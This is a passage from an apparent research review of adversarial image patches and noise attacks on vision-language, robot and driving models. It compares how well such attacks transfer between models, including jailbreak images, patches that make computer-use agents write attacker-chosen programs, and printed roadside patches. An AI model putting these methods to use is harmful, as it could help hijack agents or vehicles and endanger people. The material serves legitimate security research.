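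The paper's explanation for the better score is the smaller search space. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, whole-image noise has 150,528 colour values to adjust and one HardPatch square has 3,072. By the same calculation as for the driving patches above, with 200 random trial directions, the cosine between the estimated direction and the best one is about √(200/150,528), or 0.04, for the whole image and √(200/3,072), or 0.26, for one square. Each step in the smaller space is therefore about seven times better aligned with the best direction.

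Choosing the right squares seems to matter at least as much. When the attack took the squares in random order, its average score on MS-COCO fell from 0.84 to 0.70 on BLIP-2 and from 0.87 to 0.72 on LLaVA-1.5. Those scores are close to the 0.69 of whole-image noise, although the search space was just as small. The comparison is loose, because the 0.69 may come from other models or images, but it suggests a small region helps little if the attacker doesn't know where to put it.

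The test with blacked-out squares also serves as a control for the attack. Black squares did much worse than optimised ones, which suggests that HardPatch doesn't work simply by covering important parts of the picture. On BLIP-2, answers about images with black squares had a similarity of 0.46 to the target text "Unknown", compared with 0.43 for clean images and 0.84 for the full attack. Black squares scored 0.48 on MiniGPT-4 and 0.46 on LLaVA-1.5, while the full attack scored 0.85 and 0.87.

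These are average similarities, not success rates. The figures in the comparison of access levels are labelled "attack success", but the paper's other results tables report similarity. If these figures are similarities too, the difference between 0.69 and 0.81 is larger than it looks, because the baseline is above 0.4.

The query counts are harder to accept because they don't fit the stated settings. Testing the 49 squares and the clean image takes 50 queries, and each optimisation step uses 200 random changes, so the first step would already take the total past 150. With up to 100 steps per square, a full run could need tens of thousands of queries, although the paper gives its usual total as about 100 to 300. The figure of 150 must come from other settings, and without them a reader can't check whether HardPatch needs half as many queries as noise.

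Most of the experiments used a limit of ε = 16/255 for both attacks, but it is unclear what this limit restricts. If it restricts how far each pixel may move from the original photograph, the best noise attack must be at least as good as HardPatch, for the reason given earlier, and the noise attack's lower score of 0.69 would show only that the search failed to find the best noise. If the squares replace the photograph, as the paper's description of the method suggests, each attack can produce images that the other cannot. The value of the limit is also uncertain in places, because a comparison labelled ε = 8/255 gives the same HardPatch scores, to three decimals, as the averages of the main results, which appear to use 16/255. Whole-image noise caught up with HardPatch when its limit rose to 64/255, but the noise was then easy to see.

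The attack also worked on closed models of the time. On ImageNet photographs, it reached a similarity of 0.76 on GPT-4V and 0.77 on Claude 3.5, slightly below its 0.81 on Qwen2-VL.

HardPatch's advantage depends on making new squares for each image. In the universal version, the attacker ranks the squares by their average effect over the whole test set, then optimises one set for all images. This version needed more queries and scored lower because the sensitive parts differ between photographs. On BLIP-2, squares scored about 0.84 on the images they were made for and 0.72 to 0.74 when tested on a different dataset.

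## Why attacks optimised on one model often fail on another

Attacks that can change every pixel of an image often fail just as completely as patches do when tried on a different model, so a patch's small area can't be the main reason it transfers poorly.

Bailey and colleagues found that their exact-sentence attack did not transfer between LLaVA-13B and BLIP-2 in either direction. They then optimised one image on LLaVA-13B and InstructBLIP at once by adding the two models' losses. The image succeeded in 99.8% of trials on LLaVA-13B and 80.6% on InstructBLIP, but never on BLIP-2, the model InstructBLIP builds on.

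The image did have some effect on BLIP-2, whose loss fell from about 5 to between 3 and 4 during the optimisation on the other two models. If the loss is an average over tokens (words or parts of words), the typical probability of each correct token rose from about 0.7% to between 2% and 5%, which is far too low to produce a whole sentence. Even this result favours the attack, because Bailey and colleagues tried several step sizes and starting images and reported the run with the lowest final loss on BLIP-2. An attacker without access to BLIP-2 couldn't have identified that run.

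They suggested that a larger ensemble, meaning more surrogates attacked together, might transfer better.

### A test on more than 40 models

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues tried larger ensembles and varied the models systematically. They looked for images that make a VLM comply with many different harmful requests. Most of their models came from Prismatic, a set of open VLMs that combine different encoders, language models and training data. They added 18 VLMs of their own, for a total of more than 40. The encoders were CLIP, SigLIP, and a combination of SigLIP with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text.

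Schaeffer and colleagues optimised an image to make compliant answers to a set of harmful requests more probable, then tested it with new requests. Claude 3 Opus, a language model from Anthropic, scored how harmful and how useful the attacked model's answers were, so an attack could succeed without the answer matching any text exactly.

In one study, researchers first optimised adversarial images against 30 models, one model at a time. Each attack succeeded on its own model within 500 gradient steps, but none of the images transferred to any other model. Transfer failed even when the two models shared an encoder or a language model, and whether or not the language model had safety training.

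Next they attacked three ensembles of eight models each. Each image worked on all eight models in its ensemble but failed on every model outside it. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one.

Schaeffer and colleagues then tested transfer between models that started from identical weights and differed in one detail of their training, where transfer should be easiest. The table gives the approximate scores Claude 3 Opus assigned. The surrogate itself scored about 87.5%.

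| How the victim's training differed | Score without the attack | Score with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| One or two extra datasets | 15% | 40% to 60% |
| Three passes through the same data instead of one | 30% | 40% |
| Two training stages instead of one | Not stated | No transfer |

Continued training gradually weakened the attack. Versions of the surrogate trained for 1.25 or 1.5 passes through the data were more vulnerable than those trained for two or three. A developer who keeps training a public model may therefore unintentionally weaken old attacks on it.

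Larger ensembles did help when all the models were closely related. An attack optimised on eight surrogates scored close to the maximum on a ninth model, except when the ninth was the one trained in two stages. This test favoured the attacker because the surrogates could include both earlier and later versions of the victim, which someone who knows only that a product uses some CLIP encoder would not have.

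Schaeffer and colleagues leave open the possibility that transferable jailbreak images exist. They lacked the computing power to try more elaborate methods, and they note that other researchers have reported transfer between open VLMs under different conditions.

### Two explanations from the same experiments

The first explanation is that the models' connectors were trained differently. In two-stage training, developers train the connector alone while the language model stays fixed, then train both together. One-stage training skips the first step, so the connector has different weights when joint training begins. Schaeffer and colleagues think this is why the attack didn't transfer, and conclude that the way image vectors enter the language model matters greatly.

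This would also explain why sharing an encoder didn't help. An attack on a whole VLM finds image vectors that have the right effect after passing through that model's connector, and a different connector transforms those vectors differently. However, the evidence comes mainly from one comparison. The connector is probably not the only obstacle, since *MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found similarly poor transfer between early-fusion models, which process images and text together in one network.

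The second explanation is that images give the attacker too much freedom. Schaeffer and colleagues compare their attack with one that adds 20 pieces of text to a prompt. With a vocabulary of 160,000 pieces, there are about 10¹⁰⁴ possible additions. An image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 colour values with 256 settings each, so the number of possible images has about 1.9 million digits. The optimisation can easily find one that works on the surrogate for reasons that don't apply to other models. This freedom would also explain why eight models were no harder to attack than one.

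The size of the search space can't be the whole explanation for poor transfer, because attacks on image classifiers also have enormous freedom and often do transfer. If it were, a patch should transfer better than a whole image, since it has fewer values to adjust. That restriction may not matter much, though, because the number of ways to fill a 60-pixel square still has about 26,000 digits.

### What happens to patches

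Bailey and colleagues did not report separate transfer results for patches. Two later studies optimised patches on several VLMs at once, but only one tested a patch on a VLM that was not used to optimise it.

Hoscilowicz and Janicki (2025), in *Adversarial Confusion Attack*, wanted to stop AI agents from reading web pages. Their attack has no target text. It maximises the entropy of the model's next piece of text

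H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where p(v) is the probability of piece v and the sum runs over the 50 most likely pieces. Entropy is high when the model considers many continuations about equally likely. They optimised on four small open models, two from the Qwen family and two from the LLaVA family.

The attack had a whole-image version and a patch version, called an adversarial CAPTCHA after the tests websites use to keep out bots. The patch was a 224 by 224 pixel square in the centre of a 1,024 by 576 screenshot, covering about 9% of its area.

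They divided the entropy for the attacked image by the entropy for the clean image or for random noise, whichever was higher. A value of 1 means that the optimisation did not raise entropy above that baseline. The table shows the best average for each version.

| What the attacker may change | Models used in the optimisation | Models not used |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel, to any colour | 5.08 | 1.65 |
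| Every pixel, by up to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 | 2.30 | 1.13 |
| The square, to any colour | 3.05 | Not reported |

Hoscilowicz and Janicki give no results for the patch on unseen models, so their study doesn't show whether it transfers. Its effect was uneven even on the models used to make it. The ratio was between 3.19 and 4.43 on three of them but only 1.17 on LLaVA-1.6.

The two columns differ in the number of surrogates as well as the victim. For the right-hand column, Hoscilowicz and Janicki optimised on only two models from one family and tested on a model from the other. Having fewer surrogates may explain part of the fall from 5.08 to 1.65.

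They also tested whole-image attacks on closed products. When the attack could change colours without limit, GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o described scenes that weren't there, while Gemini 3.0 described the picture as static or noise. Attacks limited to faint changes fooled none of the products. They don't report testing the products on ordinary random noise, so the optimisation may have had little to do with the invented scenes.

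Aichberger and colleagues tested a patch on an unseen VLM, attacking agents that operate a computer from screenshots. Their patch covers about a seventh of the screen and stays in a fixed place, such as the middle of the desktop background. Each colour value can change only slightly, so the patch is closer to local noise than to a sticker. The attack succeeds only if the agent writes the exact program the attacker chose.

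The agent ran on Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, an open VLM from Meta, with a screen parser, a program that marks and lists the items on the screen. Aichberger and colleagues first made patches for one prompt and one screenshot, then universal patches for every combination of 12 prompts and 12 screenshots. The table gives the range of success rates across two target programs and two kinds of screen. The middle column shows results when the model always chose the most likely next piece of text, and the last column shows results when it drew each piece at random according to its probabilities.

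| Patch and test | Most likely text | Random draws |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt and screen, tested on the same ones | 100% | 100% |
| One prompt and screen, tested with new prompts | 57% to 100% | 31% to 66% |
| One prompt and screen, tested on new screens | 0% | 0% |
| Universal, tested with new prompts and screens | 100% | 75% to 90% |
| Universal, tested with a new parser as well | 40% to 98% | 24% to 71% |

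A patch made for one screen failed on every other screen, even with the same model and patch position. Training on 12 screens solved that problem, and the resulting universal patches also kept much of their effect with a different parser.

Aichberger and colleagues optimised a patch on three versions of Llama 3.2 Vision: the 11-billion-parameter model before and after instruction training, and the 90-billion-parameter model after it. The patch succeeded on each of the three in at least nine out of ten trials. It failed on the fourth version, the 90-billion-parameter model before instruction training, although it made that model slightly more likely to output the target program.

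The surrogates included both sizes and both kinds of training, so the target was new only in how it combined them. Optimising against the ensemble produced a patch that worked on three particular models, not on the Llama 3.2 Vision family. Together with Schaeffer and colleagues' results, this suggests that a shared family name doesn't reliably indicate whether two models are similar enough for an attack to transfer between them.

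### Fitting the surrogate too closely

A perturbation can lower the loss by using features that many models share or by using peculiarities of one model's weights. The loss does not distinguish between the two, so minimising it does not favour the shared features.

Hoscilowicz and Janicki's results suggest that a better fit to the surrogates, the models used in the optimisation, can come with worse transfer. They tried three step sizes with unlimited colour changes. The smallest steps gave the highest average ratio on the surrogates, 5.08, but only 1.14 on unseen models. The largest steps gave 3.27 and 1.65. With small steps, the optimisation may have settled on patterns that only the surrogates responded to. But every run had 50 rounds, so large steps probably also changed the picture more, and a bigger change may disturb any model.

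One remedy is to use several surrogates and vary the image during optimisation. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared whole-image attacks that try to make a closed model describe a different picture. AttackVLM, a 2023 attack run here with one surrogate encoder, succeeded on at most 3% of images on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. M-Attack, which uses several CLIP encoders, reached 40%, 40% and 85% respectively.

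M-Attack's random cropping also contributes to this result, alongside its ensemble. In every round, M-Attack takes a random crop of the altered image and moves that crop's vector towards the vector of a random crop of the target picture. This forces different parts of the image to carry the target's content. Iablochnikov and Rogachev's random cropping was meant to do something similar for patches. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of cropping from that of the ensemble.

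### When the pixels fall on a different grid

Transfer can also fail because the victim's token grid divides the perturbation differently. To measure how shifts against the grid affect the gradients an attack follows, Zhao and colleagues took two random crops of the same image, kept the target fixed, and compared the gradients where the crops overlapped. The cosine similarity fell below 0.1 once the crops shared less than 80% of their combined area. The gradients stayed much more consistent on ResNet-50, a convolutional network without a token grid.

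One proposed explanation is that changed tokens alter the attention weights, which changes the gradient for every token. The gradients also have sharp peaks, so two similar patterns a few pixels apart hardly overlap.

Their method, M-Attack-V2, reduces the problem by averaging the gradients from ten crops in each round. If the gradient for one crop consists of a part that all crops share and a part specific to that crop, averaging K crops keeps the shared part. The variance of the rest is at most

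σ²/K + (K − 1)ρσ²/K

where σ² is the variance for a single crop and ρ is the average correlation between the crop-specific parts. If ρ is near zero, ten crops reduce the variance to about a tenth. This is the same principle as averaging over positions for a patch.

Without averaging over crops, success on GPT-6 Astra fell from 68% to 57%. This is only moderate evidence that averaging helps, because the full attack scored 60% on the same model in the main comparison, apparently with the same settings. With 100 image pairs per test, an 11-point difference isn't much larger than the variation between runs.

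Zhao and colleagues made these measurements on gradients while optimising whole-image noise. They didn't test how often a finished patch still worked after being shifted. The best evidence for patches is that Bailey and colleagues needed a much larger patch area once the position was random. They tested only one model, so their result shows that alignment matters but not how much transfer is lost because of it.

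Models resize and tile images differently, so a different target model can easily change the alignment. Gemma 3, for example, scales the whole screenshot to a square, which would turn Hoscilowicz and Janicki's 224-pixel square into a rectangle 196 pixels wide and 348 high. The attacker can prepare for this by including several kinds of resizing in the optimisation, but only for processing they anticipate.

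Zhao and colleagues also conclude that transfer is hardest between encoders with different token sizes, but their figures suggest that the difficulty depends on the direction of transfer. They optimised noise on one encoder and scored how well it transferred to another encoder's vectors, using 1,000 images. The table covers four CLIP encoders, two whose tokens are 16-pixel squares and two whose tokens are 32-pixel squares. Higher scores mean better transfer.

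| Squares on the surrogate | Squares on the victim | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 16 pixels | 0.53 to 0.57 |
| 16 pixels | 32 pixels | 0.27 to 0.39 |
| 32 pixels | 32 pixels | 0.49 to 0.58 |
| 32 pixels | 16 pixels | 0.53 to 0.61 |

Noise optimised for encoders that divide images into large squares lost none of its score on the encoders that use small squares, but noise optimised for small squares lost more than a third of its score on the encoders that use large ones. This may be because attacks on large squares produce broader patterns, which an encoder with a finer grid can still detect. Attacks on small squares may rely on details that disappear when the encoder turns a larger area into one token.

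An attacker can gain more from using an encoder trained in the same way as the victim's than from matching its token size. Noise optimised on CLIP ViT-L/14 scored only 0.10 to 0.13 on three DINOv2 encoders, which also divide images into 14-pixel squares. It scored 0.45 and 0.34 on OpenAI's CLIP encoders with 16-pixel and 32-pixel squares.

### Changing the picture or giving an instruction

Some whole-image attacks, including M-Attack, transfer well, but they have a different goal from the failed attacks above. M-Attack tries to make the model interpret the image as a different picture, while Bailey et al. and Aichberger et al. tried to make the model carry out an instruction hidden in the image.

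Attacks that make a model misidentify an object transfer more easily than attacks that make it write an exact sentence. Any useful encoder must represent dogs differently from cats, so noise that makes one encoder represent an image as a dog may do the same to another. No ordinary image means "write this exact sentence, whatever the user asks", so the attacker has to find vectors that happen to produce the sentence in one language model, and there is no reason to expect them to produce it in another.

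Bailey and colleagues tried moving an image's vectors close to those of a written instruction. In informal experiments, they couldn't get close enough to change the model's behaviour. Image and text vectors occupy different regions even when the model treats them alike, so the method that changes what a picture appears to show doesn't simply extend to instructions.

Partial transfer is also almost impossible to see when an attack has to produce exact text. The shorter of the two programs that Aichberger and colleagues used is 33 tokens long. If each token has a probability of 99.9%, a model that samples its tokens writes the whole program in about 97% of trials. If the probability falls to 90% on another model, the success rate is about 3%. A model that always chooses the most likely token would still write the program correctly at 90%, but it would fail if a different token were more likely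 at even one position.

Schaeffer and colleagues found almost no transfer even though they accepted harmful answers in any wording, so strict scoring doesn't fully explain the failures. But they optimised the attacks towards exact answers, so the attacks may have fitted the surrogate's way of producing them.

Even attacks on a picture's content transfer unevenly. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested M-Attack with noise of up to 16/255 on four open VLMs and two sets of photographs. An attack counted as a success if a judge model rated the similarity between the VLM's answer and a description of the target picture above 0.5.

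| Victim | ImageNet | Flickr30k |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17.3% | 3.5% |
| InternVL3-8B | 68.1% | 13.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 59.9% | 25.7% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 31.0% | 13.4% |
| Average | 44.1% | 14.1% |

M-Attack averaged 14% on Flickr30k but reached 44% on ImageNet against the same models, so the Flickr30k figure is not a general estimate of how well the attack transfers. Li and colleagues suggest that the Flickr30k result is lower because each photograph has five human captions, and one short answer can't cover everything they mention. The reference text also differs, since for ImageNet the judge compared the answer with the victim's own description of the target picture, which is probably closer in style to the victim's other answers than human captions are.

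Li and colleagues' own attack, MPCAttack, adds DINOv2 and a small VLM, InternVL3-1B, to the surrogates and optimises their combined features. It raised the averages to 63% and 30%. Removing the CLIP encoder weakened the attack more than removing any other type of surrogate. The attack scored 89% on InternVL3-8B with ImageNet photographs, but one of its surrogates is a smaller version of that model.

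Recent closed models remain vulnerable to whole-image noise. M-Attack-V2 made GPT-6 Astra describe something close to the target picture in 60% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 61% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 97%. These rates use a similarity threshold of 0.3, which is easier to meet than Li and colleagues' 0.5. When the answer had to match all the keywords that people had chosen for the target, the rates were 20%, 16% and 48%. When Zhao and colleagues reduced the noise limit from 16/255 to 4/255, none of the attacks they tested exceeded 20% on the GPT-6 models, even at the 0.3 threshold.

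A patch can also target how the model processes the image instead of an exact output text. The robot patches in *When Robots Obey the Patch* transferred between related models by disturbing the model's features and attention.

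## When patches do transfer

In simulated robot tasks, driving scenes, infrared images and closed chatbots, patches have worked on models that weren't used to optimise them. These successes usually combine several conditions, such as closely related models, a lenient attack goal and a loss on image features. A high success rate alone doesn't show which condition mattered, so the most useful evidence comes from comparisons that change only one condition.

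### A common ancestor

*When Robots Obey the Patch* tests one attack, UPA-RFAS, on robot models that vary in how closely they are related to the surrogate. The attack makes a single square patch of 50 by 50 pixels, which covers 5% of the camera image. The two surrogates are OpenVLA-7B, trained on recordings of real robots, and a version of it fine-tuned on LIBERO-Long, one of the four sets of simulated tasks in LIBERO.

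The paper labels the results from these surrogates "physical" or "simulated" according to each surrogate's training data. Both sets of results come from the simulator, so the 40.25% given earlier for the physical setting was not measured on a real robot. The table shows the share of tasks each victim completed.

| Victim | Relation to OpenVLA-7B | No patch | Patch from the LIBERO-Long surrogate | Patch from OpenVLA-7B |
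|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-oft-w | Descendant, fine-tuned on all four task sets | 98.25% | 5.75% | 40.25% |
| OpenVLA-oft | Four descendants, each fine-tuned on one task set | 97.00% | 43.50% | 61.50% |
| π0 | Different design, training data and training method | 92.00% | 86.00% | 83.50% |

The patches greatly reduced the descendants' performance but had little effect on π0. Each figure comes from 400 attempts, so π0's drop of 6 to 8.5 points is probably real, but the model still completed more than four fifths of its tasks. The best patches from earlier methods left π0 with success rates of 88.5% and 89%.

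The four OpenVLA-oft models also show how much a closer surrogate can help. On LIBERO-Long, four patches from earlier methods cut task success from 94% to 3% or 4% when the surrogate was the version fine-tuned on LIBERO-Long. When the same methods used plain OpenVLA-7B as the surrogate, success stayed at 80% to 90%. The researchers had also optimised the more successful patches on LIBERO-Long images, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of training the surrogate and the victim on the same tasks from the effect of using familiar images.

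A shared encoder can be enough for a patch to transfer when the attacker only wants to make the answers worse. In *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*, Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026) designed a universal patch for infrared images, a grid of curved dark lines placed on a person. They used an evolutionary search to find the pattern that moved the encoder's vectors furthest from those of clean pictures of people. The search did not use gradients or the language models' answers.

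They then measured how well four VLMs built on the CLIP encoder ViT-L/14 described the patched images. A judge model scored the captions from 0 to 100. Captions of clean images scored between 63 and 69, and the patch lowered these scores by 15 to 19 points. LLaVA, OpenFlamingo and BLIP-2 have different connectors, but their scores fell by similar amounts. Three simpler infrared patterns lowered the scores by 4 to 12 points, so the optimised shape accounts for only part of the damage.

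A different connector may have stopped the jailbreak images of Schaeffer and colleagues from working, even when the encoder was the same. The infrared patch, by contrast, corrupts the encoder's output, so every connector receives corrupted vectors.

### A loss on features

UPA-RFAS also attacks the features instead of the robot's actions. Write z for the vector that the surrogate's encoder and connector produce from a clean image, and z̃ for the vector from the patched one. The feature loss has two parts, and the attack maximises both:

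L₁ = ‖z̃ − z‖₁

L_con = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, z̃ᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(zᵢ, z̃ⱼ)/τ) ]

L₁ adds up the absolute changes in the vector. L_con has the same form as CLIP's training loss, but the attack raises it. L_con is high when a clean image's vector is less similar to its own patched version than to the other patched images in the batch of N. Because sim is cosine similarity, L_con depends only on the direction of the vectors, so L₁ mostly controls how far the patch moves them and L_con controls the direction in which they move.

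The argument for transfer assumes that a matrix A approximately converts the surrogate's features into the victim's. If the error of this conversion changes by no more than e when the patch is added, then

‖change in the victim‖ ≥ σ_min(A) · ‖change in the surrogate‖ − e

where σ_min(A) is the smallest factor by which A can scale a vector. As long as that factor isn't close to zero, a large change in the surrogate forces a change in the victim.

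The researchers fitted such a conversion, which explained about 65% of the variance in the victim's features. The best-matched directions in the two feature spaces were almost perfectly correlated. These results make transfer plausible but don't guarantee it, because σ_min(A) depends on the worst-matched direction. The inequality also doesn't predict whether a changed vector will make the robot fail.

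Two more losses use the language model. The attention loss considers the 30% of text tokens with the most attention on the clean image. It falls as the patch's share of that attention grows, and adds a penalty unless the patch's gain exceeds the largest gain of any other visual token by a set margin. The semantic loss averages the vectors of the visual tokens under the patch, then pulls this average towards phrases such as "pick up" and "left" and away from the robot's actual instruction.

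Before each round of patch updates, the attack also adds noise of up to 2/255 to the camera image to cancel the patch's effect, so the patch has to work despite the noise. This is meant to imitate a surrogate with some adversarial training, since perturbations made on such models tend to transfer better between image classifiers.

The researchers removed these parts one at a time, using OpenVLA-7B as the surrogate and the four OpenVLA-oft models as victims. Lower task success means a stronger attack.

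| Version of the attack | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full attack | 61.50% |
| Without the added noise | 62.25% |
| Without the attention loss | 62.50% |
| Without the semantic loss | 63.50% |
| Without L₁ | 64.00% |
| Without L_con | 70.75% |
| Without L₁ and L_con | 85.75% |

The feature loss accounts for nearly all of the transfer. Without it, the attack does no better than the best earlier method, which left task success at 84.5%. The surrogate, the victims and the default patch size are the same throughout, so the evidence for this condition is among the clearest.

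The attention and semantic losses changed the result by only one or two points, which could be chance with 400 attempts. The semantic loss can even weaken the attack. The robots completed 71.25% of their tasks when its target phrases were only action words and 75% when they were only directions, both more than without the semantic loss.

Success on the surrogate also predicts transfer poorly. In the paper's white-box test, the robot completed no tasks under one earlier method's patches and 0.5% or 2.75% of tasks under UPA-RFAS patches, depending on the surrogate. On OpenVLA-oft-w, however, it completed 41.25% and 65% of tasks under the earlier method's patches, far more than under those from UPA-RFAS.

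The researchers also tested the patch on a real robot in three tasks and repeated the trials three times. The robot failed every time, including when they moved the patch. If this means nine independent runs, the true failure rate could still be as low as about two thirds. The test shows the patch can work outside the simulator but is too small to estimate how often.

### Several surrogates and random crops

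PhysPatch, the driving attack by Guo and colleagues, combines a feature loss with several surrogate models and transfers to closed products. It makes a separate patch for each photograph, so each patch only has to work on one scene. The main goal is to make the model respond as if there were a stop sign when there isn't one.

The attack works as follows:

1. GPT-4o picks a region of the scene where someone could plausibly put up an advertisement, such as a wall or the side of a parked vehicle.
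2. The attacker generates a picture of the target and passes it through three CLIP encoders.
3. The optimisation changes the pixels in the chosen region so that the encoders produce similar vectors for the driving scene. It compares the vector for the whole image and a compressed version of the vectors for its separate squares.
4. In each round, the attack enlarges a random crop that covers 50% to 90% of the scene. The crop always contains the centre of the patch, because a crop that missed the patch would provide no gradient for it.
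5. The region shrinks during the optimisation until it covers about 1% of the image.

Guo and colleagues asked each victim to describe the object most likely to influence the car's next driving decision. An answer counted as a success if GPT-4o rated its similarity to the target description at 0.5 or more. On 992 photographs, they compared PhysPatch with other attacks that used the same surrogates, patch area and limit of 16/255. The table shows the success rates of four of these attacks.

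| Attack | LLaVA-1.6-13B | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM | 8.3% | 1.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| M-Attack | 27.8% | 29.4% | 22.0% | 10.0% |
| FOA-Attack | 30.9% | 34.3% | 24.1% | 13.4% |
| PhysPatch | 38.4% | 40.3% | 26.1% | 14.5% |

On Gemini 2.5 Flash, PhysPatch reached 25.4% and FOA-Attack 21.0%.

The whole-image tests by Zhao and colleagues did not show whether M-Attack beat AttackVLM because of its extra surrogates or its random crops. Here both attacks used the same three encoders, and M-Attack still did 17 times as well on GPT-4o, so using several surrogates is not enough by itself. M-Attack's random crops are the most likely reason for the difference, though the attacks may differ in other ways.

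PhysPatch's own additions matter less. Removing any one of them lowered success on GPT-4o by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points. For example, success fell from 40.3% to 37.5% with ordinary random crops, which may miss the patch.

Guo and colleagues report no results for a patch of random noise, but AttackVLM provides a partial control. Its patch, of the same size and strength, almost never led the closed models to report a stop sign, so disturbing that part of the image isn't enough to cause that answer. GPT-4o's result is less independent than the others because the researchers also used GPT-4o to choose the region, draw the target picture and judge the answers. LLaVA-1.6-13B, which they used for none of these tasks, scored nearly as high.

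All of the models attacked here date from 2025 or earlier. The whole-image attacks on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 described earlier also match features over random crops, so PhysPatch could conceivably transfer to newer models. However, those attacks changed every pixel, while PhysPatch changes only 1% of them.

### Area and strength

Guo and colleagues also varied the size and strength of the patch on 100 photographs.

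| Patch width | Share of the image | Limit ε | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 pixels | 0.6% | 16/255 | 33% | 13% | 21% |
| 120 pixels | 1.0% | 16/255 | 36% | 14% | 26% |
| 150 pixels | 1.6% | 16/255 | 42% | 14% | 30% |
| 120 pixels | 1.0% | 4/255 | 18% | 4% | 10% |
| 120 pixels | 1.0% | 8/255 | 31% | 11% | 22% |
| 120 pixels | 1.0% | 64/255 | 41% | 17% | 31% |

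Nearly tripling the patch's area raised success by nine points on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash but hardly changed it on Claude Sonnet 4. Doubling the limit on pixel changes from 4/255 to 8/255 had a larger effect, while quadrupling it from 16/255 to 64/255 added only three to five points. With 100 photographs, many of these differences could be due to chance, but very faint patches clearly did worse. A patch therefore doesn't need to be free to use any colour in order to transfer.

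Patch size mattered much more for the robot patches. With OpenVLA-7B as the surrogate, *When Robots Obey the Patch* reports that the OpenVLA-oft models completed 79.75% of their tasks when the patch covered 3% of the image, 61.5% at 5%, 39% at 7% and 20.75% at 10%. The researchers placed the patches where they wouldn't cover any objects. As a control, they tested a random-noise patch in the white-box setting, where it lowered task success from 76.5% to 71.7%. They don't report results for noise patches of different sizes on the victim models, so some of the larger patches' effect may come from their size rather than their pattern.

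Printing made PhysPatch weaker. Guo and colleagues chose ten street scenes, made a patch for each, printed the patches and photographed them in place. They had optimised the patches to work despite changes in angle, distance and brightness, and to use colours that a printer can reproduce.

| Victim | Successes in the image file | Successes after printing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
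| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-90B-Vision | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

After printing, FOA-Attack succeeded once on GPT-4o, once on Llama, and never on the other two models. Ten scenes are too few to rank the models, but the success on GPT-4o shows that a printed patch can transfer to a closed product.

### Roadside displays and the transfer rate

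The driving patches by Fernandez and colleagues have the highest reported transfer between VLMs of different designs. In the crosswalk scenario, a simulated car approaches a pedestrian at 30 km/h, and the patch hangs on a bus shelter. When the car is ten metres from the crosswalk, the patch takes up 5% to 7% of the image's width, so a square patch covers less than 1% of the image. In the highway scenario, the car travels at 85 km/h, and the patch is on a billboard.

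Fernandez and colleagues made one patch for each of three driving models and tested it on the other two. They summarise the results with a transfer rate:

transfer rate = ASR on the victim / ASR on the model the patch was made for

A rate of 1 means the patch works as well on the victim model as on the model it was made for. The next table gives the crosswalk results, with the paper's rates and those recalculated from its success figures.

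| Patch made for | Victim | ASR on its own model | ASR on the victim | Rate in the paper | Rate by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | OmniDrive | 76.0% | 58.3% | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Dolphins | LeapVAD | 76.0% | 62.1% | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| OmniDrive | Dolphins | 84.4% | 61.7% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| OmniDrive | LeapVAD | 84.4% | 68.5% | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| LeapVAD | Dolphins | 71.7% | 65.2% | 0.91 | 0.91 |
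| LeapVAD | OmniDrive | 71.7% | 72.1% | 0.85 | 1.01 |

The last row is wrong in the paper, which gets 0.85 by dividing 72.1% by OmniDrive's own 84.4% instead of LeapVAD's 71.7%. The highway results contain the same mistake, giving 0.87 instead of 1.01. Correcting both raises the average transfer rate from 0.815 to 0.84 at the crosswalk and from 0.833 to 0.85 on the highway.

The correction hardly changes the average, but it undermines one of the paper's explanations. Fernandez and colleagues argue that OmniDrive's different encoder, EVA-02-L, partly protects it, and that transfer is strongest between Dolphins and LeapVAD, which they describe as CLIP-based. At the corrected rates, OmniDrive is the most exposed of the three models, with an average incoming rate of 0.89 at the crosswalk. The strongest transfer in both scenarios is from LeapVAD to OmniDrive, which have different encoders.

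The corrected ranking isn't reliable either, because it depends on the denominator. If we divide every result by the victim's own ASR, OmniDrive becomes the least exposed model, with an average of 0.77. The raw success rates barely differ. Patches made for other models had an average success rate of 63.5% on Dolphins, 65.2% on OmniDrive and 65.3% on LeapVAD.

A transfer rate can also be high because the patch was weak on its own model. If a patch succeeds 10% of the time on its own model and 10% on another, its transfer rate is a perfect 1. LeapVAD's patch has the highest transfer rates partly because it had the lowest success on its own model, although it was also the most successful patch on both other models.

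Each result comes from five simulated drives, with 8 to 12 frames per drive. Even if the frames were independent, the 95% confidence interval around a 65% rate would extend about 13 points in each direction. Frames from the same drive resemble one another, so the real uncertainty is larger. In their other study of these models, which used the same optimisation settings, the highway patch for LeapVAD succeeded in 81.7% of frames, compared with 73.9% here.

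These results don't show that using more surrogates helps. A patch optimised on all three models succeeded in 64.3% of cases on Dolphins and 69.8% on OmniDrive. A patch optimised on LeapVAD alone did slightly better, at 65.2% and 72.1%.

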